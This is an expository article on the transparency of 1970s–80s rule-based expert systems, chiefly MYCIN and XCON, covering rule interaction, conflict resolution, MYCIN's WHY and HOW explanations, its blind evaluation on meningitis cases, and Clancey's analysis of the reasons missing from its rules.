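# Transparency and unpredictable rule interaction in large expert systems

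## Rule-based expert systems and the promise that they could be read

A rule-based expert system is a computer program that stores specialist knowledge as IF-THEN rules and applies them to one case at a time, such as a patient's infection or a customer's order for a computer. Artificial intelligence researchers built the best-known examples in the 1970s and 1980s. Many of these researchers expected such programs to be easier to inspect, correct and extend than ordinary software, because a person could read the rules one by one.

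Two of the most famous expert systems differed in how well they met that expectation. MYCIN, a Stanford University program that advised doctors on infections and antibiotics, could show the rules behind its conclusions. XCON, which Digital Equipment Corporation used to configure its computers, grew to several thousand rules, and its maintainers found them increasingly hard to change. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, noted that writing XCON's knowledge as rules "was supposed to make it easier to manage the knowledge base". They added that maintenance was still expensive, though they thought the money was well spent. Correcting an error could mean redesigning a set of rules because of how they interacted with older ones.

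### The parts of a rule-based system

*The Origin of Rule-Based Systems in AI*, a survey by Davis and King first published in 1977, divides a rule-based expert system into three parts. The rules, or production rules, are IF-THEN statements. Working memory stores facts about the current case; rules test their conditions against it, and their actions change it. The rule interpreter, or inference engine, chooses a rule that fits the current facts, carries out its action, and repeats the process with the updated facts.

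A rule in an expert system can affect another only by leaving a fact in working memory, where any other rule may respond to it. In a conventional program, by contrast, one procedure calls the next by name, at a point the programmer has picked. Davis and King regard the indirect channel between rules as perhaps the most fundamental characteristic of the design. In their view, it makes rules easy to add but also makes it hard to work out what a set of rules will do.

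### Backward and forward chaining

Three invented rules for a parcel office are enough to show the interpreter at work.

- Rule 1: IF the parcel contains a battery, THEN the parcel is hazardous.
- Rule 2: IF the parcel is hazardous AND the destination is overseas, THEN the route is sea.
- Rule 3: IF the route is sea, THEN the parcel needs waterproof wrapping.

Backward chaining, MYCIN's method, starts from a goal and tries the rules that could establish it. Suppose a clerk wants to know whether a parcel needs waterproof wrapping, and the system's working memory is empty.

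1. Only Rule 3 can establish the need for wrapping. Its condition is that the route is sea. Memory holds no route, so finding the route becomes a new goal.
2. Only Rule 2 can establish a sea route. Its first condition is that the parcel is hazardous, which becomes the next goal.
3. Only Rule 1 can establish that. Its condition concerns a battery, and no rule concludes anything about batteries, so the program asks the clerk. The clerk answers yes.
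4. Rule 1 runs and adds "hazardous" to memory.
5. The interpreter returns to Rule 2 and its remaining condition. No rule concludes anything about destinations, so the program asks again, and the clerk answers "overseas".
6. Rule 2 runs and records the sea route. Rule 3 then runs and records the need for wrapping.

If the clerk had answered no at step 3, Rules 1 and 2 would both have failed and the question about the destination would never have come up.

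Forward chaining, the method used by XCON and by R1, as XCON was called until 1981, starts from the facts and runs any rules whose conditions they meet, without being given a goal. This time the clerk enters both facts at the start, that the parcel contains a battery and that its destination is overseas.

| Cycle | Rules ready to run | Rule the interpreter runs | Fact it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rule 1 | Rule 1 | The parcel is hazardous |
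| 2 | Rule 2 | Rule 2 | The route is sea |
| 3 | Rule 3 | Rule 3 | The parcel needs waterproof wrapping |
| 4 | None | None; the program stops | None |

Rule 1 still matches the facts on the second cycle. The table omits it because, to avoid endless loops, most interpreters don't run a rule twice on the same data.

### Conflict resolution

In that run only one rule was ready at a time, so the interpreter had nothing to decide. Now suppose that the knowledge engineer, the person who turns an expert's knowledge into rules and maintains them, adds a general rule for foreign post:

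- Rule 4: IF the destination is overseas, THEN the route is air.

Suppose also that a parcel has only one route, so recording a new one erases the old. Rules 1 and 4 are now both satisfied on the first cycle. When several rules are satisfied at once, the interpreter chooses one by a method called conflict resolution.

If the interpreter takes the lowest-numbered rule first, Rules 1, 2 and 3 run as before, recording a sea route and a waterproof wrapping. Rule 4 then runs last and replaces sea with air, so the parcel with the battery goes on a plane in waterproof wrapping it needed only for the ship. If the engineer moves Rule 4 to the top of the list without changing the wording of any rule, Rule 4 runs first, Rule 2 later overwrites its result, and the same parcel goes by sea.

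This is rule interaction, in which the effect of one rule depends on which other rules are present or have run. It also occurs in real programs. Davis and King describe programs that the psychologist Allen Newell wrote to simulate people searching their memory for a digit. Some of them behaved very differently even though they differed only in having two rules swapped.

A fixed order is one of five methods in Davis and King's survey. An interpreter may also rank the facts, follow a network of precedence between rules, prefer the rule that ran most recently or that matches the newest fact, or prefer the most specific rule. *Conflict resolution*, a set of student notes, illustrates specificity with a rule about something that "has wings and swims", which is chosen over a rule about something that only has wings. OPS-5, the language in which R1 was written, favours rules that match the data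 most recently added to working memory, according to *Conflict Resolution*, a set of notes on that language. In the parcel office, a preference for new facts would make the route depend on the order in which the clerk enters them. If the destination is entered last, Rule 4 runs first and the parcel goes by ship, but if the battery is entered last, Rule 4 runs last and the parcel goes by air.

The obvious fix is to add a condition to Rule 4 that nothing in memory marks the parcel as hazardous. This works under either method, but whoever adds the condition has to know about Rules 1 and 2.

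In *The Organization of Expert Systems*, Stefik, Aikins and colleagues (1982) set out the conditions under which an interpreter can apply rules in any order: the data and the knowledge are reliable, neither changes with time, and the program only adds conclusions to memory and never withdraws them. They add that most real tasks do not meet these conditions. Rule 4 does not meet them because it states a general practice that has an exception, as much expert knowledge does.

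MYCIN avoided most problems with rule order in another way. Its interpreter gathered all the rules that could conclude something about the current goal and, in general, ran them all. An engineer could therefore "throw the rule in the pot", in Davis and King's phrase, and be sure that the interpreter would find it. MYCIN still had to reconcile rules that pointed to different answers, and it did so with certainty factors, which are numbers from -1 to 1 that represent how strongly the evidence supports or opposes a conclusion.

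### What the builders claimed

The case for building programs this way rested on four claims: that an expert could read each rule, that the knowledge was separate from the program that used it, that the rules were modular, and that a user could trace every conclusion. Some of these claims could be true even if others were false.

Readability had the most direct evidence behind it. Stefik and colleagues reproduce one MYCIN rule: if a patient has a primary infection of the blood, the culture came from a normally sterile site, and the organism probably entered through the gut, then there is suggestive evidence (0.7) that the organism is *Bacteroides*. A specialist in infections could dispute that without knowing any programming. Bruce Buchanan and Edward Shortliffe, who worked on MYCIN at Stanford, edited a book about the project in 1984. Its chapter *Knowledge Engineering* states, "One of the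 key ideas in constructing an expert system is transparency", meaning that the system should be understandable even though its task is complex. Transparency mattered partly because the system had to improve through criticism from people who did not know how its code worked. In the 1974 version, Shortliffe, acting as knowledge engineer, could type a new rule in restricted English. The program translated it into internal code, printed its own English version, and prompted him to approve or correct it. The team did not yet try to get the medical experts to use the tool themselves.

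The separation of knowledge from program grew out of an earlier Stanford system, DENDRAL, which inferred the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements. Its first version held the atomic weight of carbon in the code of a function, which somebody had to rewrite whenever the chemists needed a new element or isotope. The team moved such facts into tables that the code consulted, and adding one became trivial. Bobrow and colleagues make the same point with a payroll program. An ordinary payroll program contains a lot of tax law, but in a form that serves only one use. If the law were stored separately, the same knowledge could also be used to work out the effect of two more deductions. MYCIN's developers took the principle further and tried to keep all its medical knowledge out of the interpreter. According to *Knowledge Engineering*, this did make it simpler to add knowledge, "but not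 to the extent we had hoped".

Modularity is the claim that a person can add, remove or change a rule without looking at the others. *Major Lessons from This Work*, the closing chapter of the 1984 book, describes MYCIN's rules as chunks of knowledge meant to be "used, understood, or modified independently of other rules". William Clancey, in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, recalls that Shortliffe and Buchanan set out to find "a simple, uniform formalism, which was easy to modify". Davis and King propose demonstrating modularity by removing rules one after another. They say many systems will still behave more or less reasonably, whereas a conventional program will generally break down if an arbitrary procedure is missing. They suspect that expert systems would do well on this test partly because their rules often overlap, so that one covers for the loss of another. The contrast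 is real, but behaving reasonably is a weak standard, because a system can meet it and still give a wrong answer for a patient whose case needed the missing rule.

MYCIN's builders retreated somewhat from their assumption that an expert could always write a new rule without examining the rest. *Knowledge Engineering* reports that some experts did better when they could see similar rules, largely because they found it hard to choose a certainty factor without something to compare it with. The builders had also assumed, "incorrectly" by their own account, that experts need not learn how the interpreter worked. An expert sometimes had to understand how the program would use a rule before writing it.

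As for tracing, a definition by Edward Feigenbaum that Stefik and colleagues quote made it part of the knowledge engineer's job to "construct and explain lines-of-reasoning". In medicine, a system almost had to explain its reasoning to be used. The MYCIN team assumed that doctors would not take advice from what *Major Lessons from This Work* calls "an unexaminable source of expertise", so they had the program keep a record of the rules it had run and use it to answer questions.

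Such a record is only as clear as the rules in it. Davis and King give the example of a MYCIN rule of the form "if A seems true and B seems true, that is more evidence for A", which looks circular. The rule's author included A as a condition because B is very rare, and a doctor who did not already suspect A would find a question about B odd. The wording of the rule does not show that the condition is there to keep the conversation sensible.

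### Three meanings of "transparent"

The word "transparent" conflates three properties of a program. The first is that a person can read each rule. The second is that a person can trace a past conclusion back through the rules and facts that produced it. The third is that a person who has read the rules can predict what the program will do with a new case, or with an old case after someone changes a rule.

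The parcel office has the first two properties. All four rules are in plain English, and if a customer asks why the battery went by air, the record accurately shows that Rule 4 ran because the destination was overseas. But the customer cannot predict from the rules alone how the next parcel will travel, because that also depends on the method of conflict resolution and perhaps on the order in which the clerk types the information.

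Davis and King saw this gap early. They wrote that even for very simple tasks, the overall behaviour of such a system "may not be at all evident from a simple review of its rules". Their example is a program by Donald Waterman that adds two single-digit numbers by counting. A conventional procedure for this takes five short lines, with a visible loop. Waterman's version has five rules, one of which has a condition that amounts to "the second number is known, and the running total has never been set". This condition prevents a step meant to happen once from happening again, which the conventional procedure ensures by the position of the line. Waterman's program also writes new rules as it runs, and by the time it has added 4 and 2 it has seven more than it started with. It would not add at all if its fifth rule came before its first.

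The comparison is a little unfair to the rules. Waterman's program stores its results for later use and works out the order of the digits itself, while the five-line procedure does neither, and Davis and King grant that a plainer version could be smaller. But their explanation does not depend on this example. To follow a rule-based program on paper, a reader must keep the whole of working memory in mind and scan the entire rule set again at every cycle. The rules mostly show what knowledge the program may contain, and much less how it works. In a conventional program, the sequence of steps is often visible while the knowledge is harder to see. Davis and King judged rule-based programs to be "in general, less transparent than equivalent procedural routines" when the behaviour of the whole program is what matters.

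They thought some rule-based programs were more opaque than others. Backward chaining seemed to them the easiest kind to follow, because it resembles one way people reason. Forward chaining with an elaborate method of conflict resolution was generally harder to understand, and the effects of changing the rules were correspondingly harder to foresee. MYCIN belongs to the easier kind, while XCON, as a forward-chaining system, lies closer to the harder one. On this account, XCON would have been harder to predict than MYCIN even if it had never grown larger.

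## MYCIN: answering WHY and HOW from a record of the rules used

MYCIN's builders started in the early 1970s with infections of the blood and later added meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord. Laboratories can take a day or two to identify an organism, so a doctor with a very sick patient often has to prescribe before knowing the cause. MYCIN worked out which organisms were most likely or most dangerous and looked for drugs that would work against them.

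The doctor typed answers to the program's questions at a terminal. *Annotated Typescript of a Sample MYCIN Consultation* reproduces a session from June 1978, which opens with a notice that the program will advise on "an appropriate choice of infectious disease therapy". A session usually took 50 or 60 questions, according to *Major Lessons from This Work*. MYCIN had 450 rules and about 1,000 further facts stored in tables. Its list of possible causes had 120 organisms, but rules linked evidence directly to only 25 of them. The program reached the rest through the tables or the patient's earlier cultures.

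### From a debugging command to WHY and HOW

MYCIN's explanations began as a tool for its programmer. Shortliffe added a command, RULE, that displayed the rule the program was working on in LISP, the language MYCIN was written in. The command was useful because MYCIN reasoned by backward chaining and asked a question only when a rule required the answer. At the project's weekly meetings, the researchers agreed that displaying the rule in English would partly justify the question to a doctor. They wrote a translator, and by MYCIN's first journal article, in 1973, a user who typed RULE saw the current rule in English, which was the only explanation MYCIN could then give.

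This history comes from *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a chapter of the 1984 book about the project. The team admitted that they could not remember when anyone first proposed making the system transparent, and that it would be misleading to call explanation a primary focus of the original plan. *Major Lessons from This Work* gives a slightly different account, in which the team tried "from the start" to let doctors see the rules and the reasoning. Both may be true, since the team could have had this aim early without spending much time on it.

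The Stanford team spent much more time on explanation after 1973, when G. Anthony Gorry of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published a paper that they came to regard as a landmark. Gorry's group had written a program to advise on acute kidney failure using decision analysis, a mathematical method of choosing between actions whose results are uncertain. The program made good decisions, but Gorry doubted that the method was enough. He argued that experts could improve such a program directly only if it explained its reasoning in terms a physician could understand. It had to identify the steps and facts in each deduction so that the expert could correct them, and users had to be able to find out easily what information it contained about a subject.

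Gorry was writing about the experts who help build a system. The Stanford team thought his requirement applied equally to the doctors who would use one, and judged that RULE did not meet it. A single rule is one step of a deduction, and RULE did not show the other steps.

Randall Davis, who wrote the survey with King, had meanwhile joined the project. For his doctorate he wrote TEIRESIAS, a program meant to let a medical expert correct MYCIN's rules without a knowledge engineer. Deciding which rule in a chain caused a wrong answer takes considerable expertise, and TEIRESIAS largely left that decision to the expert, who therefore needed to see the whole chain. Davis replaced RULE with WHY, which a user could repeat to trace the reasoning from the current question up to the program's topmost goal. He also added HOW, which let the user follow the other branches of the reasoning down. By the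 second journal article, in 1975, explanation was one of the project's main topics.

Shortliffe worked separately on having MYCIN answer questions in ordinary English, which a doctor could type after the program had given its advice. He knew that handling English fully was too much for part of a dissertation, but Kenneth Colby, then at Stanford, persuaded him that matching keywords would be enough, because doctors discussing infections use a limited vocabulary. Carli Scott then expanded this part of the program with help from Clancey, and by late 1976 the team considered the explanation features highly polished.

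### Turning rules into English and keeping a record

*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, reports that the finished facility needed a way to translate rules, a record of each consultation, and small programs that used these to answer questions.

The translation relied on the fact that the team built every rule from a library of about 60 primitives, which are basic functions such as SAME, for testing a fact, and CONCLUDE, for recording one. Each primitive came with an English template containing blanks. Rule 009, for example, has the condition `(SAME CNTXT MORPH COCCUS)`. The template for SAME turns it into a statement that the morphology of the organism is coccus, meaning that the organism is round. The rule's action is `(CONCLUDE CNTXT IDENTITY NEISSERIA TALLY 800)`. Another template gives the meaning of each position after the word CONCLUDE:

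- the thing the rule is about, here an organism
- the attribute, here its identity
- the value, here *Neisseria*
- how certain the rule's conditions are
- the certainty factor, with 800 standing for 0.8

The templates also let the program search the rules by content. To find every rule that could conclude *Neisseria*, for example, the program went through its existing list of rules that concluded anything about identity and kept those with *Neisseria* in the third position of a CONCLUDE. MYCIN could also translate a new rule at once, without anyone having to write a separate description to store with it, provided that the rule's author had used only the standard parts.

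The record had to preserve the order of events and the reasons for them. MYCIN's working memory, which Shortliffe describes in *Details of the Consultation System*, showed only what the program had concluded, and Davis's history tree recorded how it had reached those conclusions. Each node of the tree held a goal, such as identifying an organism, along with the questions the program asked and the rules it tried to reach that goal. The tree also recorded whether each rule succeeded and, if it failed, why. Each new goal a rule created had its own node below the first.

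MYCIN answered questions using small programs called specialists, each of which handled one type of question. One group answered WHY and HOW by explaining what MYCIN was doing at that moment. A second group answered general questions about the rules and tables, such as whether blood is normally sterile. The third answered questions about the current patient.

### Following WHY up and HOW down

Scott and colleagues print a dialogue that uses both commands. MYCIN's fifteenth question about a patient with an organism in the blood is whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. The user types WHY. Since the word alone could mean several things, the program first displays its interpretation, which is that the user is asking why it matters whether the infection began in hospital.

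It then gives its current goal, to determine the category of the organism, and displays Rule 037, separating the three conditions already established from the one that remains. The established conditions are that the organism is gram-negative (a result from a standard staining test), rod-shaped, and facultative (able to live with or without oxygen). The remaining condition is that the patient did not catch the infection in hospital. If that is so, there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes many gut bacteria. The rule has a second conclusion, weak evidence (0.1) for *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, which the program puts last because it does not concern the current goal.

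The user types WHY again, this time to ask why the category matters. MYCIN answers from one level higher in the tree. It is trying to identify the organism, and Rule 003 can help once the category is known. One of the rule's conditions is already met, because the culture came from a normally sterile source. If the organism also shares certain properties with a member of its category, there is strong evidence (0.9) that it is that member.

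HOW works in the opposite direction from WHY, tracing a conclusion back to the evidence for it. Every line on the screen has a number, and the user picks the line with the conclusion that the organism is facultative. MYCIN replies that Rule 027 gave evidence of 0.8 for facultative and 0.2 for anaerobic (unable to live in oxygen), and that it has accepted facultative. The user then asks how MYCIN established that the organism is gram-negative. MYCIN replies "You said so" and refers to question 11.

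Every chain of HOW questions ended at an answer of this kind or at something already in the rules and tables. MYCIN did little to check what users typed. The computer scientist John McCarthy once told it that a culture from a male patient came from amniotic fluid, the fluid around a fetus, and MYCIN accepted this. A HOW question about the source of that culture would presumably have produced the same three words, which would have been accurate but no help in finding the mistake.

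The first WHY in the dialogue shows what Rule 037 will conclude if the infection did not begin in hospital, but a user who is about to answer that it did learns only that this rule will fail. Other rules may depend on the same answer, and WHY does not list them. HOW is somewhat more useful for looking ahead, because the user can ask how MYCIN will pursue a goal it has not yet reached. The reply predicts the method MYCIN will use in its next steps with that patient, but not the result.

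### Rules that failed and rules that never ran

A doctor may be more interested in why MYCIN rejected a diagnosis than in how it reached one. The history tree recorded why rules had failed, but it had no entries for rules the program had never tried. In those cases, a specialist had to search the rules for ones that could have produced the conclusion and work out what had stopped them.

In one of Scott and colleagues' examples, the user asks why MYCIN ruled out streptococcus. The program finds that only Rule 033 could have suggested streptococcus, and that the interpreter never tried this rule because one of its conditions, that the organism is round, was already false. If the user then asks why the organism is not round, the program answers that it is definitely a rod.

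To handle such questions, the program looked up each word in a dictionary of about 1,400 terms, compared the sentence with about 50 patterns to decide which specialist should answer, and filled in the details from the remaining words. The team described the method as crude. A user asking about a particular organism had to name it in every question.

Two of the published answers show rule interaction in MYCIN. In the first, the user asks how the program used the fact that an organism grew with or without oxygen. Three rules had used the fact, five others had failed because of it, and another nine would have used it but had not succeeded. The user could ask why each of those nine had not succeeded. The fact was thus relevant to 17 rules, and the people who wrote them need not have had one another's rules in mind. Reading any one rule would not reveal this, but the specialist could assemble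 the whole list by searching the rules and the tree.

The second answer explains why MYCIN did not use Rule 112. The program replies that running it would have made the reasoning circular, and offers to display the circle:

1. MYCIN wanted the identity of the organism and tried Rule 021, which required information about an earlier organism that might be the same.
2. To find that earlier organism it tried Rule 005, which required the current organism's relation to oxygen.
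3. To find that, it tried Rule 031, which required the organism's category.
4. To find the category it could have used Rule 112, but this rule required the organism's identity, which was the original goal.

The four rules form a circle only when all of them are present, and the interpreter avoided it by leaving out the last one. An engineer adding Rule 112 would have had to trace the chain through three other rules to foresee that the new rule would sometimes not run. After a case in which the circle arose, the engineer could use the history tree to have it printed.

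Davis designed TEIRESIAS to read all the rules that reach a given conclusion and summarize what most of them have in common. This summary was called a rule model. When a user asked how it decides that an organism might be *Pseudomonas*, MYCIN could reply that such rules generally use the site of the culture, the staining test and the organism's shape, and that the last two tend to appear together. It then listed five rules for the user to inspect. The summary does not cover what happens when several of the rules run on the same patient.

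### Where the explanations depended on other code

The specialists could read the rules but not the rule interpreter. Scott and colleagues list three ways to give an explanation program access to how an interpreter works: the program can read the interpreter's code, it can consult a stored description, or a programmer can build the necessary knowledge into it. MYCIN's team chose the third. The programmer of each specialist built in their own understanding of when the interpreter tries a rule, what makes a rule fail, and where the necessary lists are.

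The answer about streptococcus depended on this kind of knowledge. Before working through a rule, MYCIN's interpreter checked whether any condition was already known to be false and, if so, skipped the rule. *Major Lessons from This Work* explains that the team added this preview because the order of a rule's conditions otherwise determined the order of the questions, which could make MYCIN look stupid. If pregnancy was the last condition, the program might work through all the earlier ones before finding that the patient was a man. To prevent this, the team combined the preview with a rule that recorded male patients as not pregnant as soon as their sex was known.

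A doctor could ask to see the rule about male patients but not the preview, which was part of the interpreter rather than a medical rule. The specialist's explanations included the preview's effects only because a programmer had written them in. If someone had later changed the preview without changing the specialist, MYCIN would have kept describing a procedure it no longer followed. The explanations were reliable only while the two pieces of code matched, though the risk of a mismatch was modest in a small project whose members knew the code.

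Therapy posed a larger problem because doctors consulted MYCIN for treatment advice. The program had to cover the likely organisms with as few drugs as possible, while allowing for earlier treatment and the organisms' drug sensitivities. The first version did this in LISP code outside the rules, so the specialists had no rules to translate. A doctor could find out how MYCIN had identified an organism but not why it had chosen a particular drug.

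In *Details of the Revised Therapy Algorithm*, Clancey describes how he added the missing explanations. He had wanted to move the choice of drugs out of LISP and into rules so that the specialists could access it. But finding the smallest adequate set of drugs requires many comparisons between alternatives, which are awkward to write as IF-THEN rules. The therapy section ended up as a few rules that called special procedures.

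Calculating doses raised a similar difficulty. Scott worked on this with Sharon Bennett, a clinical pharmacist who joined the project in the mid-1970s. They put what they could into rules, left the more mathematical parts as functions, and then adapted those functions so that MYCIN could explain the doses too. This is some evidence that ordinary code can also provide explanations, with enough work. With rules, the team did not have to write a new explanation for each piece of medical knowledge.

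Even when the specialists had full access, they could answer the wrong question. In 1979 and 1980 the group held seminars on MYCIN's unsatisfactory replies. Many replies lacked the medical reasons behind a rule, a fault that Clancey later studied in detail. Others went wrong because the program did not use the user's earlier questions or misinterpreted what the user wanted. The group found simple questions that could mean four or five different things, depending on the user's knowledge, the state of the case and the earlier conversation.

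### What the survey and the blind test measured

The team at first guessed that doctors would insist on explanations, then tested this with a questionnaire in 1980. Teach and Shortliffe's *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes* reports answers from 146 physicians, although a footnote in *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* gives the number as 200. Of the 146, 85 had registered for a course on medical computing at Stanford. The other 61 were the 41% who replied from a random sample of 149 Stanford faculty members and affiliated local doctors.

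The physicians rated 15 statements about what a computer consultant should be able to do, on a scale from -2 to +2. The statement that it should be able to explain its diagnostic and treatment decisions had the highest average, 1.42, followed by portability and easy access at 1.14. The physicians were much less demanding about accuracy. The statement that a system should never make an incorrect diagnosis scored -0.45, and the one that it should never make an error in treatment scored -0.25. When half of those who took the course filled in the form again afterwards, their demands had risen overall, but the order of importance was the same.

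The sample was narrow. Teach and Shortliffe caution in a footnote that they cannot generalise with certainty to the country's physicians, though they later write that they see no reason to expect very different results from a national survey. A more serious limitation for judging MYCIN is that the questionnaire covered computer consultants in general, and respondents did not judge the quality of MYCIN's answers to WHY and HOW. It was also easy for them to agree that a system should explain itself, because the form did not require them to give up anything in return. The result supports the team's decision to work on explanation but does not show how well they succeeded.

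The best test of MYCIN's medical advice is in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, by Yu, Fagan and colleagues, first published in 1979. *Production Rules as a Representation for a Knowledge-Based Consultation Program*, by Davis, Buchanan and Shortliffe, had reported by October 1975 that MYCIN had begun to perform well on blood infections. But an earlier evaluation on such infections was hard to interpret because the judges knew which advice came from the program and disagreed about the right treatment. Yu and colleagues therefore hid the source of the advice from their judges.

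A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods picked ten difficult cases of meningitis from the records of a county hospital, making sure to include tuberculous, fungal, viral and bacterial infections. The researchers gave the same written summary of each case to MYCIN and to eight people at Stanford: five faculty specialists, a research fellow in infectious diseases, a resident and a medical student. They added the treatment the hospital had given, which made ten prescriptions per case. Eight specialists from other institutions then rated all 100 prescriptions without knowing who had written them or that a computer was involved. They could rate a prescription as equivalent to their own, an acceptable alternative, or not acceptable.

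| Prescriber | Ratings of "equivalent" or "acceptable" (of 80) | Cases in which a majority accepted the treatment (of 10) | Cases in which the drugs missed a treatable organism (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 | 0 |
| Five faculty specialists, average | 55.5% | 4.4 | 0.4 |
| Research fellow | 60% | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 57.5% | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 45% | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 30% | 1 | 3 |

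MYCIN narrowly had the highest score, with 52 favourable ratings to the best faculty member's 50. A statistical test showed that the ten prescribers were not all equally good, but this is unsurprising because they included a medical student, and it does not establish that MYCIN was better than the specialists. Yu and colleagues considered the small number of cases their main limitation. *Major Lessons from This Work* draws the safer conclusion that outside experts disagreed with MYCIN no more often than with Stanford's own specialists. In the three cases where MYCIN failed to win a majority, it had prescribed penicillin alone, and many or most of the judges wanted a combination of drugs.

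The study tested only MYCIN's advice. The judges had to see the prescriptions in a standard format, because a printed chain of numbered rules would have revealed which ones came from the computer. A program that produced the same prescriptions but could not explain them would have received the same score. Yu and colleagues list the ability to justify recommendations among MYCIN's other possible benefits to doctors, and they leave open whether practising physicians would accept the program.

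The main evidence that the explanations were useful comes from MYCIN's builders, both medical experts and knowledge engineers, who found them valuable for debugging. Shortliffe wrote RULE for a similar purpose. The builders did not quantify the benefit, and they knew the system far better than a visiting doctor would.

MYCIN's developers intended from the beginning to test it on hospital wards but never did. A trial there might have shown whether doctors treating real patients asked WHY, and whether the answers affected what they prescribed. Shortliffe, van Melle and colleagues (1976) described MYCIN as operational in a research setting and said that routine clinical use would require further evaluation. The team stopped work on its knowledge of infections in 1978, and it never entered routine use. It covered too few kinds of infection and ran on computers that were too expensive for most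 hospitals. Doctors had to type in laboratory results that were already on other computers in the same building, and they could not enter an important fact until the program prompted them for it, so most preferred to telephone a specialist.

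## GUIDON, NEOMYCIN and XPLAIN: adding the reasons behind the rules

MYCIN could show a doctor which rules it had used, but it could not explain the reasons behind them. A doctor who knew the medicine could often supply those reasons, but a medical student usually could not. This became a practical problem when Clancey tried to teach students from MYCIN's rules.

Clancey's teaching program, GUIDON, used MYCIN's rules and patient cases and added its own tutoring rules. According to Wallis and Shortliffe in *Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge*, it also rated each student as a beginner, advanced, a practitioner or an expert. Clancey expected the job to be straightforward because the rules had come from experts and MYCIN could already explain how it used them. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* calls it "completely surprising" how little this helped students.

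Clancey, in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of the same article, sorts the missing knowledge into three kinds:

- Strategy is the plan that decides which goals and possibilities to take up first, such as considering common causes of a disease before unusual ones.
- Structure is the classification that lets a plan refer to medical facts, such as a list of the unusual causes of bacterial meningitis.
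- Support is the reason a rule is correct.

A doctor using MYCIN wanted advice on one patient, but a student needs all three to handle the next patient alone.

### Why children should not take tetracycline

Clancey had puzzled over support since before GUIDON. He joined the MYCIN project in January 1975, and that April he wrote an essay asking why one short rule was so hard to understand. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) recalls that he knew what all the words meant but could not see why the rule was correct. In the published analysis, the rule is that MYCIN should not prescribe the antibiotic tetracycline to a patient younger than 8.

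Clancey fills in the steps between the condition and the action:

1. The child's bones are still growing, and the drug binds to them, a process called chelation.
2. This discolours the teeth, and in permanent teeth the blackening lasts.
3. Discoloured teeth are an undesirable change in the body.
4. The doctor should therefore not give the drug.

The rule contains only the child's age and the final instruction. A trace explanation displays the rules and facts that led to a conclusion, so here it would show only the rule and the age. It would be complete and accurate, but it would not mention teeth, because the program never used any fact about teeth. A trace can include a rule's justification, the reason the rule is correct, only if the program used it as one of its steps.

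The missing reason matters when the rule gives bad advice. If a child has an infection that is likely to be fatal without tetracycline, a doctor who knows that the rule is there to prevent stained teeth can decide to break it. Without that reason, the doctor could not tell whether the drug would stain the child's teeth or kill the child.

The program could work without the missing steps because tetracycline has the same effect on the teeth of every young patient, so there was no need to test for it. Clancey also found that physicians often could not say why a rule they followed was correct, or could explain it only slowly and tentatively. Even an accurate justification can always be extended. The first step above, for example, could go on to say which molecules are involved and under what conditions they bind. Clancey's solution was to stop at an idea the listener already has. Most of MYCIN's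 reasons for withholding an antibiotic come down to an undesirable change in the body, such as black teeth, and few people need to be told why that is undesirable.

Some rules need little justification because they are common sense, such as the rule that a male patient is not pregnant, or because they list the properties of a class, as many rules for identifying organisms do. Causal rules need more. Clancey wrote a small program that explained MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis by relating each one to the usual course of an infection, in which an organism enters the body, travels to a site, multiplies and causes symptoms. For a rule about alcoholism, the program explained that the condition lets organisms pass from the mouth and throat to the lungs and makes the patient more susceptible. The reader still had to know that the organism in question normally lives in the mouth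 and reaches the membranes of the brain through the blood.

Clancey argued against rewriting the rules themselves as causal steps, because a doctor cannot directly confirm many of those steps in a patient. Often the doctor works out how an organism entered the body only after identifying it. He thought a program needed both the short rules, to reach a diagnosis efficiently, and the causal knowledge behind them, to explain it.

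### A strategy hidden in the order of conditions

Rule 535 links alcoholism to two organisms that can cause meningitis. Clancey showed that the rule's five conditions serve different purposes, though they appear as a plain list.

| Condition | What it does |
|---|---|
| 1. The infection is meningitis | Sets the context and makes MYCIN determine the kind of infection first |
| 2. Only circumstantial evidence is available | Limits the rule to cases without direct laboratory evidence of the organism |
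| 3. The meningitis is bacterial | Narrows the context to one type of meningitis |
| 4. The patient is over 17 | Prevents a question about alcoholism when the patient is a child |
| 5. The patient is an alcoholic | Supplies the evidence about the organisms |

If all five conditions are true, the rule gives evidence of 0.3 for *Diplococcus pneumoniae* and 0.2 for *E. coli*. Only the fifth is a medical reason to suspect these bacteria.

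MYCIN's interpreter worked through a rule's conditions in turn, so their order affected what the program did, even though the order of conditions joined by AND makes no difference in logic. With condition 1 ahead of condition 3, the program went from the infection in general to the type of meningitis, as a doctor might. If an engineer had moved condition 3 to the top, the rule would have had the same logical meaning, but the program would have considered the type of meningitis first. MYCIN could not explain the order because the rule author's reason for it was not in any rule.

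Condition 4 rests on a social assumption that children are not alcoholics, but it has the same form as the medical conditions around it. A reader could reasonably but wrongly conclude that alcoholism leads to these infections only in adults. The condition also affects the program's conclusions as well as its questions, since the rule would provide no evidence for a 16-year-old who did drink heavily.

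MYCIN tried the rules for a goal in numerical order, which was the order in which someone had entered them. In one consultation that Clancey reproduces, the program asks in turn about surgery, crowded housing, alcoholism, infection in hospital and burns, among other things. A student who studied this sequence to learn how to diagnose meningitis would mostly have been studying the order in which the team had entered its rules. The order of conditions within a rule, however, was often deliberate, and a reader could not tell the difference by looking at the rules.

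The plan for a whole consultation was even harder to find. Rule 092, which started the process, has three conditions: gather information about the patient's cultures and current treatment, decide which organisms in the cultures need treating, and consider circumstantial evidence for others. Clancey points out that this is really a procedure written as a rule. To recover the rest of the plan, he drew a diagram of how the rules called on one another and listed the goals in the order the interpreter settled them. MYCIN determined whether there was an infection, then which kind, then whether any cultures were contaminated, and so on down to the bacteria to treat. The plan was sensible and went from the general to the specific, but no single rule stated it.

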